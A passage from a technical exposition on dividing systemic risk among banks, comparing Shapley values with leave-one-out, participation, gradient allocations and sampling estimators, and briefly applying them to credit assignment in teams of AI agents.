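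Standalone risk leaves out all of a member's interactions, and the leave-one-out contribution includes all of them in full. The Shapley value includes half of each interaction between two members. If no interaction involves more than two members, the average of the two figures is therefore exact:

$$\phi_i=\tfrac12\Big(v(\{i\})+v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})\Big).$$

For 20 banks, this takes 41 risk calculations. The average gives the correct shares of 5, 5 and 1 for the two dealers and C. It also gives the correct shares for the insurer, because variance has only pairwise interactions.

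This formula is a special case of a result that Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved in *Shapley Values* while studying how to explain the predictions of statistical models. They take any order of joining and its reverse, and average each member's marginal contributions in the two. If interactions involve at most two members, these averages are the exact Shapley values. Every other member comes before member i in one order and after it in the other, so the average includes exactly half of their interaction. If i comes first in one order, it comes last in the other, so its Shapley value is the average of its standalone risk and its leave-one-out contribution.

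Neither method is exact for the chain, because it has a three-way interaction. Averaging the standalone and leave-one-out figures gives 6.5 for A, 2.5 for B and 1 for C. These sum to 10 instead of the network's total of 9, because each bank receives half of the three-way interaction of 2 instead of a third. Averaging over the order A, B, C and its reverse gives 6.5, 1.5 and 1. These sum to 9, since figures from complete orders always sum to the total, but B's 1.5 is further than 2.5 from its exact share of 2.17.

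Subtracting a third of the excess of 1 from each of the first set of averages would give exactly 6.17, 2.17 and 0.67. This correction always works for three members, because the only three-way interaction involves all of them equally. But it saves no work, because the standalone and leave-one-out figures for three members already require the risk of every coalition. In a larger network, the excess can come from many sets of members, and an equal correction would adjust some members' shares for interactions they have no part in.

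The average also fails when three or more members can replace one another. If any one of three dealers can cause the same loss of 10, each has a standalone risk of 10 and a leave-one-out contribution of 0. The average is 5 per dealer, or 15 in total, but each dealer's exact share is 3.33.

The averages can be wrong even when they sum to the correct total. In an earlier example, A's failure reaches D through either B or C. If D's loss is 1, the exact shares are 5/12 each for A and D and 1/12 each for B and C. B has no standalone risk, and removing it changes nothing because the failure still reaches D through C. The same holds for C. The averages for A, B, C and D are therefore 1/2, 0, 0 and 1/2, which sum to 1 but don't reflect the role of B and C. Such alternative routes are common in banking networks, so an analyst can't assume that pairwise interactions are enough.

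### Four banks under expected shortfall

Tarashev and colleagues' 2010 paper gives an example of how far leave-one-out contributions can differ from exact shares even without contagion. Four banks each make up a quarter of the system, and a failed bank loses 55% of its liabilities. Bank C is the most likely to fail (0.62%) but depends little on the shock common to all banks. Bank D is the least likely to fail (0.28%) and depends most on that shock. Banks A and B lie in between. The system's ES, taken over the worst 0.2% of cases, is 18.4 cents per dollar of the system's size.

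Removing D lowers the ES to 15.3 cents, and removing C lowers it to 17.6. The leave-one-out contributions are therefore 3.1 cents for D and 0.8 for C, a ratio of almost four to one. The exact Shapley shares are 27% and 20% of the total, or about 5.0 and 3.7 cents. The shortcut ranks the two banks correctly but greatly exaggerates the difference between them. Rescaling the contributions can't correct this, because it leaves their ratio unchanged.

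Most of the discrepancy comes from the standalone figures. Every bank's probability of failure is above 0.2%, so a bank considered alone fails in all of the worst 0.2% of cases. It then loses 55% of its quarter of the system, or 13.75 cents.

| Cents per dollar of system size | Bank C | Bank D |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone ES | 13.75 | 13.75 |
| Leave-one-out contribution | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Average of the two | 7.3 | 8.4 |
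| Shapley value | 3.7 | 5.0 |

With four members, each coalition size has a weight of a quarter. The standalone term therefore contributes 3.4 cents to each bank's share, more than any other term, but the shortcut discards it. The leave-one-out term contributes 0.2 cents for C and 0.8 for D.

Averaging the two figures still gives each bank about 3.5 cents too much, which shows that interactions among three or four banks are important here. But the average reproduces the difference between the banks fairly well, at about 1.2 cents compared with an exact difference of about 1.3.

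### Credit in teams of AI agents

Recent work on teams of AI agents uses the same shortcut to estimate how much each agent contributes to the team's success. The formula is the same, but it divides a gain instead of a risk. Evaluating a coalition means running a whole team of language models on a set of tasks, so exact values take a lot of computation.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for training teams in which a planner splits a question into parts and gives them to workers. The paper states the full Shapley formula, but SHARP estimates a worker's credit by its leave-one-out contribution, which is the team's score with the worker minus the score without it. The team scores 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. The planner gets a multiple of the workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero.

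SHARP's average score on four benchmarks was 32.56, compared with 30.81 for the best competing method, which rewards all agents for the team's result without giving them individual credit. On one of the benchmarks, which has multi-step questions, the score was 50.76 with credit for both planner and workers and 47.00 without individual credit. This is good evidence that the credits are useful for training, but not that they are close to Shapley values, because the study reports no comparison with exact values.

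After training with SHARP, 12.96% of the workers had positive credit, 4.40% had negative credit, and about 83% had none. Some of the workers with no credit may have done nothing useful. But if two workers find the same fact, deleting either one leaves the answer correct, so both get zero even when the answer depends on that fact. SHARP also deletes a worker from the record of a completed run without changing what the other agents did, so any effect the worker had on them remains. Similarly, a removed bank's damage remains when an analyst reuses stored losses.

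Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, compared the shortcut with exact Shapley values. Their teams had four or five agents, plus a coordinator in some versions, so they could test every coalition. The table shows how well the ranking by leave-one-out contribution matched the ranking by Shapley value when the researchers removed agents. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical. The last two columns show how many million tokens the models processed.

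| Type of task | Rank correlation | Leave-one-out | Every coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting in Minecraft | 0.86 | 81 | 267 |
| Office work | 0.60 | 23 | 74 |
| Research in documents | 0.84 | 710 | 1,580 |
| Programming | 0.98 | 165 | 358 |

The two methods agreed most on the programming tasks, where only one agent could write code. Every coalition without it scored zero, so both methods ranked it first. They agreed least on the office tasks, where two agents had identical roles. The correlation was 0.50 when the agents worked separately and 0.10 when they shared their findings without a coordinator. Lu and colleagues explain that most agents added almost nothing to the full team but were useful in smaller ones, which is the same problem as in the example of the two dealers.

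Lu and colleagues also computed Owen and Myerson values, which account for groups of agents and the links between them. These values generally agreed with the Shapley ranking more closely than the shortcut did, but they saved little or no computation because they required all or most of the coalitions.

The choice of method made little difference when the researchers changed the agents one after another in the order of each ranking, by removing them, replacing their models or rewriting their instructions. On average, the team's success rate was only 0.4 percentage points lower with the leave-one-out ranking than with the Shapley ranking, compared with a typical rate of 38%. The shortcut is therefore a reasonable way to choose which agents to work on first. The result does not support using it to divide a cost, since a ranking can be right even when the amounts are badly wrong. The teams were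 also small. With five agents, the shortcut keeps a fifth of the average, far more than the 1/182 it keeps in Feng and Hu's network.

Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, used leave-one-out contributions to rate models in groups of three to eight. They report that these ratings track the exact Shapley values closely. But in 12 of 15 comparisons, they found no significant relationship between a model's leave-one-out contribution and its score when working alone. In a group of four, each of these two figures has a weight of one quarter in the Shapley value. The approximation leaves out the solo score, which the leave-one-out contribution does little to predict.

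### When one removal is the actual question

The leave-one-out contribution measures exactly how much the total risk would change if one member were gone and all the others stayed. A supervisor who is deciding whether to wind down a single bank needs that number, and the Shapley value would mislead. In the chain, winding down B lowers the risk by 5, although B's Shapley share is only 2.17. Winding down one of the two dealers does not lower it at all, although each has a share of 5.

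*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) concludes that Shapley values cannot detect redundancy among AI models. If two models always give the same responses, either one is dispensable, yet the Shapley value gives both positive credit. A developer deciding which model to drop should therefore look at what happens when each one is removed.

The answers hold for one removal at a time. The leave-one-out contributions of B and C in the chain are 5 and 2, but removing both lowers the risk by 5, not 7, because C adds nothing once B is gone. Removing both dealers lowers the risk by 10, although each one's contribution is zero. A supervisor considering several closures has to calculate the risk of the network that would remain after all of them.

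Leave-one-out contributions also have an advantage as charges meant to influence behaviour, because they give each bank the full reward for reducing risk. The risk of the network without a bank doesn't depend on how that bank behaves, so when the bank reduces the total risk, its leave-one-out contribution falls by the same amount. If C in the chain reduced its loss from 2 to 1, the total risk and C's leave-one-out contribution would both fall by 1. C's Shapley share would fall by only 1/3, and A and B would get the rest of the benefit. But leave-one-out charges in the chain would raise 16 to cover a risk of 9, and those on the two dealers would raise nothing.

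Feng and colleagues use the same property to train one language model as part of a team. Their training method compares several attempts at the same question. The team's score without the model is the same for every attempt, so it cancels out of the comparison. This lets them reward the model for its leave-one-out contribution even though they never run the team without it.

The meaning of removing a bank depends on how the model adjusts the remaining banks' balance sheets. Under Drehmann and Tarashev's rule, the leave-one-out contribution measures the effect of an orderly closure in which every other bank gets its money back. If the closure would leave the bank's lenders with losses, the supervisor has to add those losses to the model before calculating the remaining banks' risk.

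## Allocating from the full network's own crisis scenarios

The leave-one-out method needs n + 1 risk calculations because it simulates the network again without each member. The participation approach needs only one, for the full network. The analyst records every member's loss in every scenario, picks out the scenarios with the largest total losses, and gives each member its average loss in them. If the total risk is the ES over the worst 1% of cases, member i's share is

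$$E\big[L_i^N\;\big|\;\text{the worst 1\% of cases for }N\big],$$

where $L_i^N$ is again the member's loss when all the members are present. The shares sum to the ES because the members' losses add up to the total loss in every scenario.

Suppose two banks have no links to each other, there are 100 equally likely scenarios, and the ES is the average of the two largest losses. Only four scenarios cause a loss:

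| Scenario | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The worst cases for the pair are scenario 1 and either scenario 2 or 3, which have the same losses. The pair's ES is 11, and the participation approach assigns 5 to bank 1 and 6 to bank 2. The contribution approach also considers each bank alone. Each bank's two largest losses average 10, so each bank gets 5.5.

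Tarashev and colleagues describe participation as the most popular way to divide the risk of an investment portfolio. By 2009, both Acharya and colleagues and Huang and colleagues were using it to measure the systemic importance of banks. The method averages over a set of bad cases, so it works only with risk measures that single out such a set, as VaR and ES do, and not with variance.

### The same formula with a different risk function

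Participation looks like a rival to the Shapley value, but Tarashev and colleagues showed that it is the exact Shapley value of another risk function. Drehmann and Tarashev extended the proof to banks that lend to one another. Define

$$v_P(S)=E\Big[\sum_{i\in S}L_i^N\;\Big|\;\text{the worst 1\% of cases for }N\Big].$$

For the full coalition, this is the system's ES. For a smaller coalition, it keeps the full network's worst cases and the losses that the members have when everyone is present. When member i joins any coalition S, the risk therefore rises by

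$$v_P(S\cup\{i\})-v_P(S)=E\big[L_i^N\;\big|\;\text{the worst 1\% of cases for }N\big].$$

The right-hand side does not depend on S, so the marginal contribution is the same in every joining order. The Shapley value is the average over those orders and therefore equals this contribution. One simulation is enough because the other 2^n − 2 risk figures contain no new information.

In the chain of A, B and C, outsiders lose 4 at A, 3 at B and 2 at C, so these are the participation shares. The contribution approach gives 6.17, 2.17 and 0.67. The stored-loss method of Gauthier, Lehar and Souissi also gives 4, 3 and 2 here, but it uses new worst cases for each coalition. For the two unlinked banks above, it would give each bank 5.5, as the contribution approach does.

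Participation satisfies all of Shapley's axioms, but only for the risk function $v_P$, in which every interaction is zero. Tarashev and colleagues write that participation meets the letter but not the spirit of the fairness property. A's presence raises B's share by as much as B's presence raises A's, but both amounts are zero. Whether Shapley values reflect the members' effects on one another therefore depends on the risk function.

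### How fast risk grows with each position

An investment firm may want to know how fast its total risk would grow if it enlarged one position slightly. The gradient allocation, also known as the Euler allocation, uses this rate as the position's share. Let $f(u_1,\dots,u_n)$ be the risk of a portfolio in which position i has $u_i$ times its present size. The share of position i is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}(1,\dots,1).$$

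These shares add up to the total risk if multiplying every position by $t$ multiplies the risk by $t$, as it does for VaR, ES and standard deviation. Then $f(t,\dots,t)=t\,f(1,\dots,1)$, and differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ at $t=1$ gives the sum of the shares on the left and the total risk on the right. This is Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. Variance is multiplied by $t^2$ instead, so its gradient shares sum to twice the total.

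Tasche (2007) explains in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* that, for ES, the gradient allocation gives the same shares as participation. ES is the highest average loss over any set of cases with a total probability of 1%. Suppose the firm enlarges position i by a small fraction h. The average loss in the old worst cases becomes the old ES plus h times the participation share of i. The new ES can't be lower than that, because the old worst cases are still one of the sets it is taken over. The same holds if h is negative. The curve of ES against h therefore never falls below a straight line that it touches at h = 0. If the curve is smooth, its slope there equals the slope of the line, which is the participation share.

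In the two-bank example, enlarging bank 2 by 10% raises its worst loss from 12 to 13.2 and the pair's ES from 11 to 11.6. The 0.6 increase in ES is 10% of bank 2's participation share of 6.

The argument requires that enlarging a position increase its losses proportionally and leave the other positions' losses unchanged. This holds in an investment portfolio but not in a contagious network. If A in the chain borrowed twice as much from B, A's failure would also increase B's losses. A's participation share would then understate how fast the system's risk grows as A grows.

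### From whole members to slices

The Aumann-Shapley value, the rule that Denault preferred, connects the gradient allocation to the Shapley value. Divide each position into many thin slices and let all the slices join in random order. At almost any moment, about the same fraction of every position is present. Each slice's marginal contribution is then the rate at which risk grows in a scaled-down copy of the whole portfolio. Adding up the slices of position i gives

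$$\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

If doubling every position doubles the risk, these rates are the same in a scaled-down copy of the portfolio as in the full portfolio. The integral then equals the gradient at full size, so the Aumann-Shapley value and the gradient allocation are equal.

Slicing changes the allocation even for two independent positions. Suppose their losses have standard deviations of 3 and 4, and the firm measures risk by standard deviation. The total risk is 5, because $3^2+4^2=5^2$. Tasche gives the gradient share as the covariance of a position's loss with the total loss, divided by the standard deviation of the total loss. This is 9/5 = 1.8 for the first position and 16/5 = 3.2 for the second. The Shapley value instead averages the risk a position adds over the two joining orders. The first position adds 3 when it joins first and 1 when it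 joins second, so its share is 2. The second adds 4 or 2, so its share is 3.

| | First position | Second position | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone risk | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Gradient (Euler) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5 |

If the firm divides each position in half and computes the Shapley value of the four halves, the first position's halves get 1.94 in total and the second position's get 3.06. With thinner slices, the totals approach 1.8 and 3.2. The Shapley value of whole positions gives more weight to unbalanced portfolios in which one position is absent.

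For standard deviation, the gradient rule is the same as the shortcut that Hagan and colleagues tested on 25 assets. The large errors in that test therefore also show how far the gradient rule can diverge from the Shapley value in a larger portfolio.

### What the gradient rule does better

Denault argued for the gradient rule from the incentives of a firm's divisions. An allocation is stable if no group of divisions would have less risk on its own than the allocation assigns to it, and Denault extended this condition to divisions that leave only in part. In the example with standard deviations of 3 and 4, the Shapley value is stable for whole positions, since it allocates them 2 and 3, less than their risks on their own. But all of the first position and 80% of the second together have a risk of 4.39 on their own, while the Shapley value allocates them 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.40. The gradient rule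 would allocate them 4.36.

For a smooth risk measure that doubles when every position doubles, only the gradient rule gives a stable allocation, meaning one that never charges a mix of positions more than its own risk and charges the full portfolio exactly its risk. Such a charge is linear in the positions and touches the risk function from below at the full portfolio, so its slopes must equal the risk function's gradient there. The Shapley value's excess charge in this example is only about 0.01, which would hardly persuade a real division to leave.

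Tasche gives a more practical argument, based on how firms compare their businesses. They often use expected profit divided by risk. Suppose the first position has an expected profit of 0.38 and the second 0.62. The firm then expects to earn 1 on a risk of 5, or 20%.

| | Return on Shapley share | Return on gradient share | Firm's return if the position grows by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 19.0% | 21.1% | 20.02% |
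| Second position | 20.7% | 19.4% | 19.94% |

The Shapley shares make the second position look more profitable than average, but enlarging it lowers the firm's return. The gradient shares correctly make the first look better. Tasche proves that, if the risk measure is smooth, only the gradient shares give the right signal whatever the expected profits are. The result applies to small changes in size, the usual decision for a trading desk. A firm deciding whether to close a desk needs the leave-one-out contribution instead.

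If the risk measure is also sub-additive, a position's gradient share is never higher than its standalone risk or lower than its leave-one-out contribution. Gradient shares also suit firms that reorganise often, because merging some positions doesn't change the shares of the others. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3, merging the two larger positions raises the smallest one's Shapley share but leaves its gradient share at 0.27.

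### What the Shapley value does better

The gradient rule can give two members different shares even when they add the same risk to every coalition. Each of the two unlinked banks, for example, has a standalone ES of 10 and adds 1 when it joins the other, so symmetry requires equal shares. The gradient rule gives them 5 and 6 because bank 2's losses are more concentrated in its single worst scenario.

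Buch and Dorfleitner, in *Coherent risk measures, coherent capital allocations, and the gradient allocation principle*, prove that this defect is general. For a coherent risk measure that is smooth enough to have a gradient, the rule satisfies symmetry for all portfolios only if the risk of a portfolio always equals the sum of its parts' risks, which means that diversification never reduces risk. The rule Denault recommended therefore generally fails symmetry, which he had listed among the properties that a reasonable allocation must have.

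Csóka and Pintér's impossibility result implies that some failure of this kind is unavoidable. The gradient rule prevents defections but does not ensure equal treatment, while the Shapley value does not guarantee that members will have no reason to defect.

The Shapley value also exists for more risk measures than the gradient does. Suppose the charge on two trades is the size of the larger one, and both have size 1. Enlarging either trade raises the charge, but shrinking either leaves it unchanged, so the charge has no single rate of change. Sui and Tang show that the gradient then becomes a range of allocations, from charging only the first trade to charging only the second. The Shapley value charges each trade one half.

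A fixed item causes a different problem. In their earlier example, the charge is 2 with no trades and 6 with both. It is the larger of $2+w_1+w_2$ and $1+3w_1+2w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the sizes of the trades. At full size the second expression applies, so the gradient shares are 3 and 2. Their sum of 5 matches neither the total charge of 6 nor the 4 that the trades add. The Aumann-Shapley value averages the gradient as both trades grow together from zero to full size. The first expression applies for the first third of that growth and the second for the rest, which gives shares of 7/3 and 5/3. These sum to 4, as do the Shapley shares of 2.5 and 1.5.

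Sui and Tang studied eleven capital, collateral and related rules. The gradient shares fail to give a complete allocation for seven of them, and the Aumann-Shapley value fails for one. The Shapley value works for all eleven, although for three of them only when every coalition has a defined figure. Scaringi and Bianchetti also prefer the Shapley value for bank capital because they consider it the best compromise between simplicity, mathematical properties, representation of risk and the amount of computation required.

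### Value-at-risk and the one scenario that sets it

The gradient rule is much harder to use with VaR than with ES. For a smooth distribution of losses, a member's gradient share of VaR is its expected loss in the cases where the total loss exactly equals the VaR. This is again a measure of participation, but over a much narrower set of cases. A continuous loss has zero probability of taking exactly that value, so a simulation normally contains only one such scenario, however many scenarios are run.

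Suppose an analyst runs 1,000 scenarios for two members and uses the tenth-largest loss as the VaR. The scenarios around it are as follows:

| Rank of total loss | Member 1 | Member 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| 10 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 11 | 5 | 14 | 19 |

The scenario at the VaR gives shares of 16 and 4. Averaging the three scenarios gives 8 and 12, so the second member has the larger share instead of the first.

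Tasche recommends kernel smoothing, a weighted version of this average in which scenarios count for more the closer their total is to the VaR. The analyst has to choose the kernel's width, which controls how quickly the weights fall. For $N$ scenarios with roughly normal totals, a common choice is $0.9/N^{1/5}$ standard deviations of the total, or about 0.14 for 10,000 scenarios. The smoothed shares may not sum exactly to the VaR, but Tasche reports that the difference tends to be small.

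A cruder approximation estimates each member's loss at the VaR from a straight line fitted to all the scenarios. The slopes of the members' lines sum to 1, so the shares add up, as Tasche states, although Scaringi and Bianchetti write that this approximation no longer guarantees it. The method's weakness is that ordinary scenarios determine the slopes, while the VaR concerns rare ones.

Another formula avoids simulation by treating the system as a very large number of small banks and then correcting for the size of the real ones. Tarashev and colleagues compared its results with exact participation shares. For 24 banks of equal size, it gave one half of the banks 34% of the VaR, while their exact share was 33%. When twelve of the banks were four times as large as the other twelve, it gave the small banks 15%, while their exact share was 5%.

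*Some properties of Euler capital allocation* (2024) recommends using the same risk measure for the portfolio and for the allocation, rather than calculating ES shares and scaling them to the VaR. Although ES averages over many scenarios, its shares are noisy too. Tasche reports that Yamai and Yoshiba found estimated gradient shares to be very volatile under both VaR and ES.

### Ten banks whose shares jump

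Tarashev and colleagues constructed a system in which participation gives extreme results under VaR. Five small banks each make up 7% of the system, and five large banks each make up 13%. Every bank has a 0.27% chance of failing and loses 55% of its liabilities if it does. There is no contagion, but a common shock makes failures coincide. The table shows how each method divides the 99.9% VaR for two strengths of dependence on that shock.

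| | Contribution, lower correlation | Participation, lower correlation | Contribution, higher correlation | Participation, higher correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small banks | 34% | 0% | 28% | 100% |
| Five large banks | 66% | 100% | 72% | 0% |

At the lower correlation, the VaR is 14.3 cents per dollar of the system's size. Only the failure of two large banks produces exactly that loss, so the small banks' participation share is zero. But without the small banks, the VaR would fall by half, to the loss from one large bank's failure, so they do add to the risk. The contribution approach assigns them about a third of it, close to their 35% share of the system's size.

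At the higher correlation, the VaR rises to 15.4 cents, the loss from four small failures. The small banks now get the whole participation share, even though all ten banks have become more dependent on the common shock. The failure of one large and two small banks would cause a loss of 14.85 cents, which is between the VaRs at the two correlations. If the VaR had equaled that loss, the small banks' participation share would have been 52%.

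These jumps depend partly on the assumption that every failed bank loses exactly 55%. If that fraction varies, many combinations of failures can produce the same total loss, and every bank gets a positive participation share. Tarashev and colleagues report that the methods still differ, though less extremely.

ES reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the earlier four-bank example, bank D depends more on the common shock than bank C does, and its contribution share is 27%, compared with 20% for C. Their participation shares are almost equal, at 25% for D and 26% for C, because the worst 0.2% of cases include failures of a single bank, and C is the most likely to fail alone. If all four banks become twice as likely to fail, the worst 0.2% of cases include only joint failures. C's participation share then falls to 12% and D's rises to 31%, while their contribution shares change only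 to 17% and 29%.

### Lenders, borrowers and a pure intermediary

Contagion adds a second source of disagreement, which Drehmann and Tarashev isolated with artificial networks of nine banks. Each bank owes 87 to outside creditors, has equity of 5 and has a 0.42% chance of failing from the shock alone. Depending on the version, the bank at the centre borrows 8 from each of four banks, lends 8 to each of four banks, or does both. In a final version, it only passes money between banks, as a clearing house does. It owes nothing to outside creditors and can fail only if its borrowers do.

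The table shows each bank's share of the ES over the worst 1% of cases, as a percentage of the system's size.

| Network | Bank | Contribution | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links | Each bank | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Centre borrows | Centre | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| | Each lender | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| | Each unlinked bank | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Centre lends | Centre | 1.06 | 1.63 |
| | Each borrower | 0.57 | 0.48 |
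| | Each unlinked bank | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Centre borrows and lends | Centre | 2.06 | 1.78 |
| | Each lender | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| | Each borrower | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Centre only intermediates | Centre | 0.22 | 0 |
| | Each lender | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| | Each borrower | 0.58 | 0.52 |

When the centre only borrows, the links raise the system's ES from 4.01 to 4.95. The centre is the sole source of contagion, but the participation approach ranks it slightly below each of its lenders. The contribution approach splits the increase of 0.94 almost equally between the centre, whose share rises by 0.45, and the four lenders as a group, whose shares rise by 0.11 each.

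Drehmann and Tarashev summarise the participation approach as assigning the risk of a link entirely to the lender. This is only roughly true in their figures, where the links raise the four lenders' shares by 0.21 each but also raise the centre's by 0.19. The centre's share rises because the links change which cases are the worst, and the centre now fails in more of them. This change in the worst cases also lowers the unlinked banks' participation shares from 0.45 to 0.42, although the banks themselves have not changed.

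The pure intermediary has a participation share of zero because it has no outside creditors to lose money. But it passes failures from the banks that borrow through it to the banks that lend through it. The contribution approach gives it a share of 0.22, because removing the intermediary replaces the lenders' claims with safe ones. A supervisor who relied on participation would conclude that the intermediary did not matter.

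Two banks from the study of 20 real institutions show the same pattern in the network with concentrated links. Bank E is a major source of contagion through its borrowing. Its contribution share is 0.27% of the system's size, and its participation share is 0.20%. Bank R is heavily exposed to other banks' failures but passes on little risk itself. Its contribution share is 0.13%, and its participation share is 0.19%. A charge based on participation instead of contribution would therefore be about a quarter lower for E and almost 50% higher for R.

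### An insurance premium or a charge for causing risk

Tarashev and colleagues, like Drehmann and Tarashev, conclude that the two approaches suit different purposes. Participation gives the fair premium for insurance that covers outside creditors in a crisis. Suppose the crisis in the chain has a 1% chance of happening in a given year. The insurer would expect to pay 0.04 a year to A's creditors, 0.03 to B's and 0.02 to C's, so premiums in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2 match the expected claims. Premiums based on contribution shares would raise the same total, but A would pay for part of the cover for B's and C's creditors.

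This interpretation suits ES better than VaR. In the ten-bank example, the participation shares at the lower correlation are fair premiums only for a policy that pays when the system loses exactly 14.3 cents per dollar. An insurer that also covered larger losses would expect claims from small banks' creditors too, so it would have to charge those banks a premium.

The contribution approach is the better basis for a charge that reflects how much each bank adds to the system's risk. In the chain, A causes all the damage, but its participation share covers only its own creditors' losses. The contribution approach gives banks a stronger reason not to cause contagion. If A raised enough capital to survive the shock, the system's loss would fall from 9 to zero, and A's charge would fall by 6.17 under the contribution approach but only 4 under participation. Participation gives banks a stronger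 reason to protect themselves against contagion. If C raised enough capital to survive B's failure, the system's loss would fall by 2, and C's charge would fall by the full 2 under participation but only 0.67 under the contribution approach.

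## Estimating the value by sampling orders and coalitions

Leave-one-out contributions and participation shares take little computation because they ignore most coalitions. An analyst can also save computation by keeping the Shapley formula but averaging over a random sample of joining orders instead of all n! of them. Mann and Shapley introduced this method in 1960 in a study of the US Electoral College. The error shrinks as the analyst draws more orders, and the analyst can usually estimate the remaining error from the same draws.

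### From random orders to an estimate

The method works for any risk function:

1. Draw one of the n! joining orders at random, with the same probability for each.
2. Start with the empty coalition, whose risk is zero, and add the members one at a time in that order.
3. After each arrival, calculate the coalition's risk and record the change as the new member's contribution.
4. Repeat for m orders and average each member's recorded changes.

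Here is a run with three orders for the chain of A, B and C:

| Order drawn | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Estimate | 6.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Exact share | 6.17 | 2.17 | 0.67 |

Each order takes n risk calculations. The last one is always for the full network, so a program can run it once and reuse the result.

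The estimates are unbiased, which means that they are right on average over many runs. Each order has a probability of 1/n!, so the expected value of one recorded change for member i is

$$\sum_\pi \frac{1}{n!}\left[v(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^\pi)\right]=\phi_i.$$

This is the definition of the Shapley value, and averaging m such changes leaves the expected value the same.

The shares also add up after every draw. If the members join in the order 1, 2, …, n, the recorded changes sum to

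$$[v(1)-0]+[v(12)-v(1)]+\dots+[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{n\})]=v(N),$$

because every other term cancels. The correct total is therefore no evidence of accuracy. A single order can assign 9 to A and nothing to B and C, which also sums to 9.

A program that draws separate coalitions for each member loses this property. Hagan and colleagues estimated the variance shares of their 25 assets this way, with 100,000 draws for each, and the results sum to about 1% more than the total variance. Their printed code also wrongly caps the size of the sampled coalitions at a lower number for each successive member, so the last member's share is its standalone risk. For the chain, it would give 6.17, 0.75 and 0. The published shares can't have come from this version, because they are close to the exact covariances even for assets at the end of the list.

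### How many orders are enough

If a member's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$ across all orders, the average of m independent draws has a variance of $\sigma_i^2/m$. The program doesn't know $\sigma_i$ but can estimate it from the changes $x_{i1},\dots,x_{im}$ that it has recorded. The standard error of the share is then

$$\mathrm{SE}_i=\frac{s_i}{\sqrt m},\qquad s_i^2=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big(x_{ik}-\hat\phi_i\big)^2,$$

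where $\hat\phi_i$ is the estimated share. In the chain, A adds 4 in three of the six orders, 7 in one and 9 in two. The standard deviation is 2.27, so 100 orders give a standard error of 0.227. About 95% of such runs produce an estimate within 1.96 standard errors, or 0.44, of the exact 6.17. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many orders.

The 95% figure assumes that the average of many draws follows a normal distribution. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, object that this assumption is exact only in the limit of infinitely many orders, and that the error for a finite number is unknown unless the analyst knows how the contributions are distributed. This matters when large contributions are rare. Suppose a bank adds 100 to the loss in one order out of 1,000 and nothing in the others, so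 its share is 0.1. There is a 61% chance that a run of 500 orders misses this contribution, in which case the program reports a share of zero with a standard error of zero.

Maleki and colleagues therefore use limits that hold for any number of orders. One of them, Hoeffding's inequality, requires only the range r of a member's marginal contributions, meaning the largest minus the smallest:

$$P\big(|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2/r^2}.$$

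The probability that at least one of n members has an error of ε or more is at most n times the right-hand side, if r is the largest of their ranges. Setting this to δ and solving for m gives

$$m=\frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

All members can share the same orders, because the limit doesn't require their errors to be independent. The table shows how much sampling is needed to bring every member's error within 1% of the range with 95% confidence.

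| Members | Orders | Risk calculations by sampling | Risk calculations for exact shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 33,400 | 668,000 | 1.05 million |
| 182 | 44,500 | 8.1 million | 6.1 × 10^54 |

The number of orders that must be sampled to meet this standard hardly depends on the size of the network. Sampling is pointless for 10 members and saves little computation for 20, but it makes the calculation feasible for 182 members, where exact computation is impossible.

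An error of 1% of the range can still be large for a small member. If the analyst knows only that marginal contributions lie between zero and the total risk, the guarantee limits the error to 1% of the total, but the average share among 182 members is 0.55%. Reducing the error to a tenth of the average share would take about 14.7 million orders. If a member's marginal contribution never falls as a coalition grows, as in the chain, the analyst can use the narrower range from the member's standalone risk to its leave-one-out contribution.

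Hoeffding's inequality also allows for the worst possible distribution within the range. If the standard deviation is only a tenth of the range, the normal approximation requires about 1,300 orders for 182 members instead of 44,500. Chebyshev's inequality uses a known standard deviation without assuming a normal distribution. With the same standard deviation, it requires 2,000 orders for a single member, compared with 18,400 under Hoeffding's inequality. It requires 364,000 for all 182 members at once, because its bound on the probability of error falls much more slowly as the number of orders grows.

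### Pairing each order with its reverse

A member that joins early in one order joins late in the reverse order. If it adds more to large coalitions than to small ones, a low estimate from one order tends to come with a high estimate from the other, so averaging the two cancels much of the error.

In the chain, the six orders form three such pairs. A's average contribution is 6.5 in two of them and 5.5 in the third, so the standard deviation between pairs is 0.47. Sampling 100 orders as 50 pairs reduces A's standard error from 0.227 to 0.067. It would take almost 1,200 independent orders to do as well. C's standard error falls less, from 0.094 to 0.067.

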